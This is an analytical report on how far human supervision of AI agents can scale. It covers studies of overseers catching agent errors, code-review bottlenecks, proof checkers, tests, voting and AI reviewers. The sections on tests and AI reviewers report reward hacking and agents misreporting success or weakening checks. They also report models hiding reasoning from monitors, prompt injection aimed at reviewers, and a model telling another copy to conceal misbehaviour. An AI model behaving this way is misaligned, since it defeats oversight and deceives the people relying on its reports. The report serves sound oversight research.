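A high ratio of workers to supervisors is of little use if the supervisors' answers are wrong. Senator Markey's office cites a U.S. National Transportation Safety Board investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote agent. The companies had all assured the senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice. One incident is little evidence of how often this happens or whether the agent's workload contributed.

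*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how well people catch an AI agent's errors. It reports three studies with twelve people each, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web for its user and records its steps with screenshots.

In the initial study, each participant ran three tasks at once, and 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. The hardest task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, which ten of twelve got wrong. In six of those runs, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Another saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

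The researchers then tried to make errors easier to see. Participants judged finished answers with the help of one of three summaries, and how many of the wrong answers they caught varied a great deal:

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Text with links to the evidence | 52% | 83% |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

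Each summary was paired with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart seems to encourage this, because people can miss a badly executed step when the plan is sensible.

In their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the ordinary record with a new display built around the list of requirements. The agent now ran on GPT-5, and half of its answers were wrong. Participants judged 77% of the answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the ordinary record. The reported averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers in both cases, and that the whole improvement came from rejecting two fewer right answers. With the new display, they found errors faster, in 230 seconds instead of 271, but when they missed an error, they were more confident that the answer was right (4.8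 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6).

With so few participants, these percentages could easily be off by ten points or more. The conditions were also easier than those a real supervisor of many copies would face. In the two later studies, people checked one answer at a time, with about five minutes for each in the last study, and they knew that their job was to find errors. Several said they would not make the same effort in everyday life. If people paying close attention under these conditions caught little more than half of the errors, a supervisor of forty copies seems unlikely to do better on the same kind of task.

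### Fatigue and reflexive approval

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that attention fades through what they call approval fatigue. Agents keep asking users to approve the next action, and after many harmless requests the users stop looking closely at what they approve. Experienced developers also take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to the "irony of automation", which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine can do, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is for its rare failures. On this view, better models could make supervision worse, because a reviewer who sees one error a month has little reason to stay alert.

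The argument is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from other kinds of automation or from users' own accounts. Staff at Anthropic described the same strain when they complained of an army of copies asking for their attention. Neither their complaints nor the other evidence shows how many copies a supervisor can handle before they can no longer pay enough attention.

Companies whose employees answer escalations all day treat fatigue as a safety risk. May Mobility's letter to the senator describes a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Waymo's agents can log out when they are tired, and the system then passes their cases to someone else. An office worker who supervises AI workers between meetings rarely has scheduled breaks or a way to hand off cases.

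It is hard to tell from approval rates whether a reviewer still reads the requests. If 97% of a copy's requests are harmless, a careful reviewer approves those and catches all the bad ones, while a reviewer who no longer reads them approves 100% and catches none. The firm's records would look almost the same in both cases.

Hurried review has a similar effect on the output. Suppose a reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each case catches 80% of the errors, and one who spends five minutes catches half. If one case in ten contains an error, the careful reviewer handles four cases an hour and misses 0.08 errors, while the quick one handles twelve and misses 0.6. The quick reviewer can supervise three times as many copies, which improves all the manager's productivity figures, but misses more than seven times as many errors.

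### Planting known errors

A firm can test whether reviewers are still checking outputs by adding some it knows are wrong to their queue and counting how many they catch. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. The firm can invent the errors or reuse real near misses. For old cases with no known answer, it can have someone judge them with ample time, then compare those judgments with the ones reviewers make under their normal workload.

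The result also gives an estimate of the errors that nobody has found. Suppose a firm plants 50 errors among 2,000 outputs and its reviewers catch 35 of them, which is 70%. In the same batch they find 84 genuine errors. If they catch genuine errors at the same rate, the batch contained about

84 / 0.7 = 120

so about 36 escaped. With only 50 planted errors, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 81%, and the number of escaped errors from about 20 to 65. A firm that wants a precise answer has to plant several hundred, and its reviewers have to spend time on all of them. Someone must also make sure that the planted errors never reach a customer.

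The estimate is accurate only if the planted errors resemble genuine ones. Invented errors are likely to be cruder than those of a capable model, which might make up a plausible price for a ticket it couldn't find. Reviewers would then catch a larger share of the planted errors than of the genuine ones, and the firm would think it was safer than it is. Replayed near misses are more realistic, but they include only errors that somebody noticed.

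When copies decide what to escalate, planting errors in the supervisor's queue tests how well people answer the requests they get, but misses the cases that a copy should have escalated and didn't. The audits that robotaxi companies describe in their letters, in which a senior colleague reviews a sample of past requests, have the same gap. To find these cases, a firm has to check a random sample of the work that the copies didn't escalate, or plant difficult cases in the copies' own queue and see whether they escalate them.

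Reid and colleagues also suggest setting a maximum workload per reviewer and tracking how long cases have been in the queue, the time spent on each case and the detection rate. They say that if the load gets too high, the firm should slow the copies down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. They advise routing only risky or irreversible actions to people, and leaving some decisions entirely to people so that reviewers keep the skills needed for checking.

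A firm could use planted errors to measure its own fan-out. It would run the test with ten copies per supervisor, then twenty, then forty, and stop when the detection rate falls below what the work requires. The limit would differ between invoices and legal briefs, and the firm would need to update it with each new model. The limit would also be lower than the classic formula gives, because that formula counts a case as finished once the supervisor has dealt with it, even if the supervisor got it wrong.

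## How software firms coped with more AI code than they could review

Software is the best industry to look for a supervision limit in, because engineers adopted AI workers early and their tools record when each piece of code was written, reviewed and released. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that needs approval before it merges into the shared code. In code review, another engineer reads the change, asks for any corrections, and approves or rejects it.

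### More code and little more finished work

In the largest study of how firms coped, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) followed software firms before and after they adopted AI coding agents. The November version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026, as Woodruff (2026) reports in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

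The firms adopted agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at each new adopter with changes in the same months at firms that had not yet adopted. This removes the effect of anything that hit all firms at once, such as a downturn. The comparison is valid only if the adopters would otherwise have changed in the same way as the other firms. Chen and Stratton think this likely, because adoption dates depended partly on how long legal approval, security checks and pilot projects took.

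| Measure | Change after adopting agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Resolved tasks | +13.7%, borderline significant |
| Bug reports per developer | no significant change |

A task counts as resolved once its code is in use, so less than 40% of the growth in pull requests turned into finished work. The rest went into corrections, abandoned changes and a longer queue. The average backlog is the number of pull requests submitted per day times the average number of days each one waits for approval, so if submissions rose by 35.7% and waits by 56.1%, the backlog more than doubled.

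Firms moved engineers from writing code to reviewing it, and review labour grew slightly faster than the number of pull requests. Each resolved task took about a third less coding labour than before but about a quarter more review labour.

Part of the extra effort went into reviewing worse drafts. In the August version of the paper, Chen and Stratton report that a larger share of changes needed revision once agents came into use. Reviewers have to reread changes they send back, so a firm with this problem could relieve them by improving the drafts as well as by adding staff.

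Adding staff is also difficult. Woodruff reports that people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of the reviews, and concludes that review capacity depends on how many people understand each part of a system. A new engineer can start writing code with an agent on the first day, but it may be months before colleagues trust them to approve changes. In Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written digest of the study, a junior engineer describes a project where only one senior colleague could approve changes, and that colleague looked at them about once a week.

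In the August version of their paper, with data up to March, Chen and Stratton estimated that pull requests rose 23% and ruled out an increase in resolved tasks of more than 12%. The November version estimates that resolved tasks rose 13.7%, just above that bound. Resolved tasks may be starting to catch up with pull requests as the tools improve, although the set of firms also changed between versions.

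### The simulation to 2031

Chen and Stratton also built a model of software production and used it to project output over five years. If review stays as fast as it is now, output rises by 57.8% by 2031, or about 10% a year, and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341.4%, or about 35% a year.

In the first case, output levels off because review does not speed up, as Amdahl's law predicts. In the second case, no slow step is left, so the gains continue.

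The simulation leaves out factors that could change both figures. The first would be too low if better AI models wrote code that needed less review, even if reviewers worked no faster than today. The second assumes that only review limits output, so it would be too high if firms ran out of features worth building. The simulation is more useful for comparing the two cases than for forecasting either one, since it suggests that by 2031 a firm would get almost three times as much software if review kept pace.

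Woodruff worries about what managers will do with that difference. They can speed up review by making changes smaller and easier to understand, or make it look faster by approving more changes automatically. Both shorten the time to approval, and a firm may not find out for months which it has done.

### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found an even larger gap between writing software and releasing it. The study tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

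| Measure | Output as a multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits, the study's main measure of coding activity, rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the human work that remains at each stage, and estimate how well AI output can substitute for it. Their elasticity of substitution is 0.25, where zero would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If X is the AI's output, H is human effort and the two matter equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

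output = (½ X⁻³ + ½ H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI output (X) and human effort (H) both start at 1, doubling X raises the total by 21%, and multiplying X by a million raises the total by only 26%. Doubling both doubles the total. The equal weights are only illustrative, but with any weights, an elasticity this low limits how far more AI output can raise the total without more human effort.

Review by colleagues can explain only part of the decline in the table, because the biggest drop, from 17.3 to 2.8, comes before a pull request reaches anyone else. Developers committed code almost three times as often, and each commit was about six times as long. Some of the extra code may be useful and some may be padding, so the number of lines probably overstates how much work there was to review.

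The number of releases may understate the gain. A team that releases monthly will publish twelve versions a year whether each contains ten improvements or twenty. The study also covers mostly public projects and leaves out software that companies write for their own use.

### Whether review explains the gap

Jellyfish, the analytics company that supplied Chen and Stratton's data, gave several other explanations when it presented an early version of the paper. Teams may be waiting for requirements, design decisions, tests or deployment. Engineers may spend the time they save on extra testing or fixing old defects, which would not show up as new features. Cautious firms may use AI mainly for minor work. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, adds compliance and release procedures to these explanations. It cites data on 28 million automated build and test runs, in which activity on unfinished changes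 surged while the flow of changes into the shared code stayed flat or fell. Either slow review or failing tests would produce that pattern.

Simple arithmetic also suggests that waiting for review was not the only limit on output. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts writing and testing code at roughly 25% to 35% of the work of developing software. If AI made that part instantaneous and changed nothing else, Amdahl's law would limit the gain in output to between 33% and 54%, even if nobody had to wait for a reviewer.

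Customers may be another limit. Demirer and colleagues examined four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found that the number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in most of them. But people's total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four, and a growing share of the apps never found even a modest audience. Either the additional apps are poor or people cannot take up new ones so quickly. If the second explanation is right, adding reviewers would have let developers release more software that few people used.

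Pull requests wait over 50% longer for approval, which is the best evidence that review is a constraint. If product decisions were the only constraint, engineers would have little to submit and reviewers would get through it quickly. Some of the delay may be deliberate, because stricter approval rules also lengthen the wait, but a change that needs two approvals still takes more of reviewers' time than a change that needs one.

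Engineers and managers disagree about whether review is the main constraint. Kerner (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* that 45% of respondents to a survey by the publisher LeadDev named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. The survey reached 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe. Its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and so gains from that answer, yet more than half of the respondents didn't choose it. Review is probably the first constraint that many firms meet when coding speeds up, with others following soon after.

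### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a mid-sized software firm that doubled its merged changes within a year without doubling its reviewing, so human review was not a fixed ceiling there. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer announced that engineers, who had unlimited access to AI tools, should use AI to merge twice as many pull requests. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

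The firm had also grown, so total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose by half. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a person wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%. Given the growth in volume, these shares imply that people reviewed roughly 2.4 times as many pull requests as before and commented on roughly 1.7 times as many.

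| Human review | Before, per 100 pull requests | After, with 310 pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Review with written comments | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |

The number of commented reviews grew by two thirds, only a little faster than the number of reviewers. Nearly all the growth was in changes that people approved without comment or that no person reviewed. The table is only a rough guide to how closely people looked, because a reviewer can read carefully without commenting or leave a trivial comment. It still fits the supervision claim quite well, because commented reviews, which took visible effort, grew roughly in line with the number of reviewers.

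But those reviewers were not at their limit. He and colleagues found that the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month, both before and after the change, and an engineer can surely manage more than that. The firm had set a target for merged changes but none for careful reading, so incentives were at least partly responsible for the shortage of review. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, by contrast, engineers spent more time on review as the volume of code rose.

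Between July 2025 and April 2026, the firm's bill for Claude Code, its main AI tool, rose about 20-fold per developer, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. The researchers can't say exactly how much of the increase in pull requests AI caused, because developers chose when and how heavily to use it. Their preferred estimate is that adoption and accumulated use raised a developer's output by 46%. The effect of adoption was much clearer in newer parts of the company's code than in those from before 2022, where it was about 12% and not statistically significant.

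### Changes that nobody reviewed

Most firms that use AI reviewers still rely on people too. In Chen and Stratton's data, 79.1% of firms had adopted AI review tools, but people wrote most of the reviews and comments. It is unclear whether these tools save reviewers time. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found that those who used AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up. The tools may not help, or the teams with the worst backlogs may be the ones that adopt them.

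Some organisations let large numbers of changes through without review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. About 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use received a review, the same share as in early 2024. For accounts that use automation to submit pull requests in bulk, the rate fell below 30%. With each contributor weighted equally, review rates for AI-assisted and other pull requests no longer differed. Unreviewed AI code therefore seems to come mostly from a few very busy accounts, and the typical engineer who uses AI gets about as much review as one who doesn't.

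Review comments per thousand lines fell by about half from early 2024, including on changes with no trace of AI. Reviewers may be spreading the same attention over more code, or AI may have removed the small mistakes they used to comment on.

The number of changes AI writes is a poor guide to how many go unread. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), the payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 pull requests a week that contain no human-written code, and Google's chief executive says AI generates 75% of the company's new code. Google's engineers still approve that code. But *Level Up!* reports that a few companies, including OpenAI and StrongDM, have set up "factories" in which agents develop software with little or no human involvement.

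### Anthropic's 30,000 merges a day

The most extreme published figures come from *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (2026), which reports that Anthropic merged around 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day as of September.

That comparison overstates the growth, because the May figure is an average and the September one appears to be close to the record. Willison (2026), in a post also called *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, describes the company's chart of daily merges, which shows about 17,000 a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. Anthropic also moved from ordinary pull requests to a new review system called Antique between late May and mid-July, and engineers may divide their work differently there. But merges on a typical weekday at least doubled after the switch was almost complete, from between 6,000 and 8,000 in mid-July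 to about 17,000 in early September.

Unless the changes became much smaller, Anthropic's engineers must have spent less time on each as their number grew, or left many of them to machines. At five minutes per change, about 26 people could read 2,500 changes in an eight-hour day, but 17,000 would take 177 people and 30,000 more than 300. A large company could find 300 readers, but few organisations could train them fast enough to know the code they were approving.

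Machines check a great deal of the work. Anthropic says its systems copy the code about 25 million times a day to build and test it, or more than 800 times for every merged change even at the September peak. The company says its new bottleneck is source control, builds and automated tests. A team of seven replaced the source control system in five months, which suggests that this kind of limit is easier to remove than a shortage of engineers who understand the code.

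About a month earlier, Wilmers and colleagues had called human attention the bottleneck at the same company. Both accounts can be right, because one describes the systems that merge and test finished changes, and the other describes employees who have to direct their copies of the AI and read what they produce. Neither account shows how much the additional merges improved Anthropic's products.

### Sending less work to reviewers

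Other firms and projects accepted fewer changes or made approval stricter. One of the 21 engineers whom Chen and Stratton interviewed said that AI-generated code had caused outages at their company, which then required a senior engineer to approve all such code. Woodruff acknowledges that this is a single anecdote. Such a rule also gives more of the work to the people who are hardest to replace, which is the opposite of what He and colleagues observed.

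Open-source projects have stronger reasons to restrict submissions, because anyone can send them code and volunteers usually review it. The programmer Armin Ronacher says the project Pi automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't yet trust, and sometimes stops taking contributions for a while. He argues that when one part of a process becomes much faster, its owners may have to limit what goes in. cURL also removed a reason to send security reports when it stopped paying for them. Such rules protect reviewers but also turn away some good work from strangers.

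A firm can apply the same idea to its own staff. Woodruff advises engineers to generate half as much code, limit the size of each change and review the code themselves before asking anyone else to. InfoQ (2026) reports that engineers at the travel company Agoda don't read every line but remain accountable for specifying what the code should do and verifying the result. This saves time only if they can verify the result without reading most of the code.

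### Whether the limit moved

Replacing human reviewers with machines raises the supervision limit only if the machines catch the errors people would have caught. Otherwise those errors reach users, and the firm has ignored the limit rather than raised it. The quality of the merged code should show which happened, but studies of it have reached conflicting results.

At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat, even though a third of changes no longer had a human reviewer. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature. Data from the analytics company Faros AI are less reassuring. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* reports that in 2025, teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, took 91% longer to review them and had 9% more bugs. *Vibe Coding* reports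 that by May 2026, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than output across Faros's panel of 22,000 developers.

Chen and Stratton found that bug reports did not increase, and they used a better comparison than the one behind the 2025 Faros figures, which could partly reflect differences between teams that chose to use AI heavily and those that did not. But their paper has no data on incidents, and the firms they studied pay for engineering analytics, so they may be more careful than most. Those firms had also kept human review, so the result is little evidence of what happens when people stop reading the code.

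On this evidence, the typical firm hit the limit and responded by assigning more labour to review. The company in He and colleagues' study moved part of its review to machines, without any sudden drop in quality, and Anthropic has probably done so on a much larger scale. A firm can therefore merge more changes than its staff can read, but human reading may still limit how many it can merge safely, because reverts and bug reports count only the faults that somebody has noticed.

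## Replacing human checks with tests, proofs and AI reviewers

The fifth premise is that machines cannot take over the checking. If they can, a firm that is short of reviewers can use its chips to run more checks, and the number of AI copies it can usefully run no longer depends on how many people it has. The premise is plainly false for some tasks. For example, a program can quickly check a Sudoku solution without anyone looking at the grid. Most work has only weaker machine checks, which are listed here from the strongest guarantee to the weakest.

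| Machine check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The conclusion follows from the assumptions | Whether the formal statement says what people meant |
| Software tests | The program does what the tests expect in the cases they cover | All other cases, and qualities that the tests don't measure |
| Voting | Several copies gave the same answer | Errors that the copies share |
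| AI reviewer | Another model found no fault | Errors that it overlooked |

### Proof checkers

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture about two formulas for a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Each formula multiplies one number from every row, never using a column twice, and combines the products from all possible choices. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant is quick to compute, but Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) explains that the best known method for the permanent takes work that keeps doubling as the table grows. Valiant conjectured that no small circuit of additions and multiplications could compute the permanent.

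*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found Anthropic's proof and wrote a 70-page paper about it. The model also wrote the proof out in about 73,000 lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI released a different proof less than four hours later, with 440,000 lines of Lean, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026).

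To use Lean, an author writes the definitions and the theorem in an unambiguous formal language, then supplies the steps of the proof. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, accepts a step only if it follows by a fixed rule of logic from an axiom, a definition or something already proved. If any step fails, Lean rejects the theorem. The kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so a careless author cannot get a false step accepted.

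For mathematical proofs, more computing power can provide more supervision. A person who read one line every ten seconds would need about 200 hours to read Anthropic's proof and over 1,200 to read OpenAI's. Lean checked every step of Anthropic's proof before any mathematician did. Writing a proof in Lean used to take experts a long time, but models can now do it. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to formalise and verify OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow.

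A person still has to read the theorem to check that it states the question people cared about. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes this as the one human step left, since Lean removes the need to trust the model but cannot make this check. If an author left out a condition or defined a term in an unusual way, Lean would still accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

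VP ≠ VNP shows how easily that could happen. Anthropic's theorem covers every field, meaning every number system where one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. In some fields, 1 + 1 = 0, so plus and minus signs make no difference and the permanent equals the determinant, which is easy to compute. A theorem that the permanent is hard to compute in every field would therefore be false, and the proof needs another formula for those cases. A reader has to check how the Lean version defines VNP, not just look for the word "permanent". The Navier–Stokes proof needs similar care because its theorem concerns a fluid that starts at rest and has to be pushed, which leaves out fluids that nothing pushes.

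Reading the theorem's statement takes much less time than reading the proof. If the theorem and its definitions fill 300 lines and each line takes a minute to understand, reading them takes five hours. The reader should also use Lean to list the axioms that the proof relies on, in case the author assumed something that needed proving.

The same method works for programs, if someone can specify what the program should do. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts a list, but specifies only that the output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. The developer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, and those two conditions are enough for sorting. Nobody knows how to write such conditions for a persuasive sales letter or a contract that both sides will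 accept.

A proof can also be correct without being much use to its readers. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture has a Lean version, but the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz writes that OpenAI's write-up is not especially readable for mathematicians, in a notice for her seminar on the proof that Aaronson posted in *Podcast about the Topic*. Mathematicians who want to use the proof's ideas elsewhere still have to work out why it works.

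### Passing the tests and doing acceptable work

Software tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They are far more common than proofs because they don't require a formal statement of everything the program should do, but they check only what somebody thought to test.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured the difference this makes. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, where a model writes a change and the project's tests decide whether it succeeded. METR asked four maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 AI-written changes as they normally would. The maintainers did not know which changes came from AI.

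Reviewers disagree about code, so METR mixed the AI changes with 47 human-written ones that the projects had already merged. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human changes again, and roughly half that share of the AI changes that passed the tests. They rejected some of these AI changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they broke unrelated code or did not solve the problem.

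These figures are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each model had only one attempt, while a human developer would normally revise a change after comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. But it also told the maintainers not to count missing new tests against a change, which made acceptance easier.

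Even imperfect tests save reviewers time. Suppose copies write 100 changes, 60 pass the tests, and 30 of those are acceptable. To find the 30 good changes, a reviewer reads 60, or two for each, instead of all 100, or 3.3 for each. This assumes that the tests reject no good work. METR's maintainers checked changes that had failed the tests and found a wrongly rejected one for only one of 27 problems. But those tests came from SWE-bench Verified, so people had already screened them, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests are often too strict because they were written for one particular solution.

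Tests are better evidence than a copy's own report that it has finished. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a model that submitted work in all its runs, but an outside check found that it had solved the problem in only 44% of them.

### Runs that pass by cheating

A copy can also pass a test without doing the task, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's evaluation. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 examined runs on tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and according to Metavert, at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes were found on review to be illegitimate. At that rate, a supervisor who accepted 100 such runs because they passed would accept 16 or more illegitimate ones, and the test results would not show which.

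The rate of cheating varies widely between tests and models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives several examples. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one coding test. The software company Cursor had an AI model audit 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on another benchmark. The auditing model judged that in 63% of the successful runs, Opus 4.8 had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

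Cursor's figure shows that the benchmark score was too high, but not that the code was bad. An engineer who finds a published fix for a bug and applies it has done the job well, as long as the licence allows it. Cheating matters more when it leaves the customer with something that doesn't work, such as a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the right answers only for those. Rogero also cites a study in which the research group Transluce searched real coding sessions for agents that lied about their success or weakened the checks on their work. Transluce rated nearly 2% of the transcripts as severe cases.

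Asking a model not to cheat does not reliably help. In a METR experiment from 2025 that Rogero reproduces, a model cheated 80% of the time both with and without the instruction "Please do not cheat". It cheated 95% of the time when told to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. A better defence is to keep the tests where the copy cannot read or change them, and Rogero reports general agreement that this reduces cheating. But more capable models can find new ways around such barriers, and studies have reached conflicting results on whether they cheat more often overall.

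A second AI model can find bad runs by reading a copy's written reasoning for signs of cheating. But if the developer then trains the copy to avoid what this monitor detects, the copy may learn to hide its reasoning and keep cheating, which would make the monitor less useful.

### Voting on small steps

If there is no test, a firm can run several copies of the AI and take the answer most of them give. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* to complete a million-step task that a single mistake would have ruined.

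The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. Under the compounding law, a model that gets 99.9% of moves right would almost certainly make a mistake within the first few thousand.

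The researchers' system, MAKER, handles one move at a time:

1. A copy receives the strategy for the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It sees nothing else of the earlier work.
2. It returns the next move and the resulting position.
3. A program throws the answer away if it is very long or in the wrong format, because such answers are more often wrong.
4. Further copies answer the same question until one answer has k more votes than any other.
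5. The winning position goes to the copies that work on the next move.

Suppose each copy is right with independent probability p, and all the wrong copies give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

If copies are right 99% of the time, (1 − p) / p is 1/99, so each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong winner about 99 times less likely. This is why the cost grows slowly. A task a hundred times as long has a hundred times as many chances for error, but one extra vote in the required lead almost makes up for that. The table shows what it takes to finish a task without a mistake at least 90% of the time.

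| Steps in the task | Lead required (k) | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 3.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 4 | 4.1 |
| 100,000,000 | 5 | 5.1 |

For a task of s steps, the total cost is proportional to s × ln s. The steps have to be small for this to work. If each copy made 1,000 moves before a vote, it would rarely get them all right, and two copies would rarely agree. At 99% accuracy per move, a million-move task would then cost over ten thousand times as much as it would with a vote on every move.

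Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, with a required lead of three votes, and it made every move correctly. They had first tested the model twice on 10,000 random moves, and it got none of them wrong both times, so its errors were close to independent. In the full run, a few moves were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

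Such moves are the main danger, because voting helps only if the right answer is the most likely one. Suppose copies get a step right 40% of the time and otherwise all give the same wrong answer. If an answer must lead by three votes to win, the right one wins 23% of the time, and if it must lead by ten, less than 2%. Using more computing to collect more votes would therefore make the system wrong more often, even as its answers became more consistent. The copies of Llama that bet on popular misconceptions had this problem, since their errors were strongly correlated.

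The puzzle also has properties that most work lacks. The researchers gave the copies a strategy that determines every move, so each step had one right answer and a program could count identical votes. If ten copies write the opening paragraph of a report, they will produce ten different paragraphs, several of them good. A model could group answers that mean the same thing, as Meyerson and colleagues suggest, but its groupings would then need checking too. Meyerson and colleagues also leave open whether most important tasks split into steps this small. An ordinary program can solve the Towers of Hanoi without AI, and people can often program other tasks that they can divide into tiny steps with exact rules.

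Where the method applies, though, it considerably weakens the claim that human supervision limits how many unreliable AI workers can be used. People had to write the strategy and the instructions for a single move, which would have taken the same effort for a thousand moves or a billion.

### The case for AI reviewers

An AI reviewer doesn't need a formal statement or matching answers, so it could in principle check almost anything. Monperrus wants such reviewers to replace people for most changes. He lists four purposes of code review: finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge within the team and keeping everyone aware of changes. He thinks AI agents can serve all of them more cheaply. An agent can read the whole file, its history and its tests, while a person usually reads only the changed lines. It can also fix a defect and rerun the tests immediately.

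Much of his case is that human review achieves little. Developers at large companies spend 10% to 15% of their time on it, and he cites a Microsoft study which concluded that reviews seldom find deep logic errors. He argues that AI-written code makes this worse because it looks plausible and passes the tests, so tired reviewers approve it. He proposes having an independent agent review each change and call a person only if the agent is unsure or the change is risky.

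The point about human reviewers is convincing, and it fits the experiments in which people caught little more than half of an agent's wrong answers, but it does not show that AI reviewers do better. Monperrus reports no new experiment, and his main evidence for the agents' ability is that they solve more than 80% of SWE-bench tasks. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes counted as solutions in such scores, at least from older models. SWE-bench also tests how well a model writes code, which is only an indirect measure of how well it finds faults in code.

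He acknowledges that a model may approve a defect it does not recognise, and that a writer and a reviewer from the same model family may share blind spots. He suggests using several reviewers built on different models, including reviewers that specialise in security, and training models to admit when they are unsure. He has no full answer to prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction to the reviewer in the code, for example in a comment. The AI worker that writes the code could also insert such an instruction. During METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI shared incidents in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of its misbehaviour.

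### What shared blind spots do to the error rate

Suppose an AI worker gets 10% of its tasks wrong and an AI reviewer misses 20% of errors. If the two fail independently, 2% of all tasks are still wrong after review. Now suppose that half of the worker's errors come from blind spots that the reviewer shares. The reviewer misses all of those, which make up 5% of tasks. It also misses 20% of the other errors, which adds 1%, so 6% of tasks are wrong after review, three times as many as when the two fail independently.

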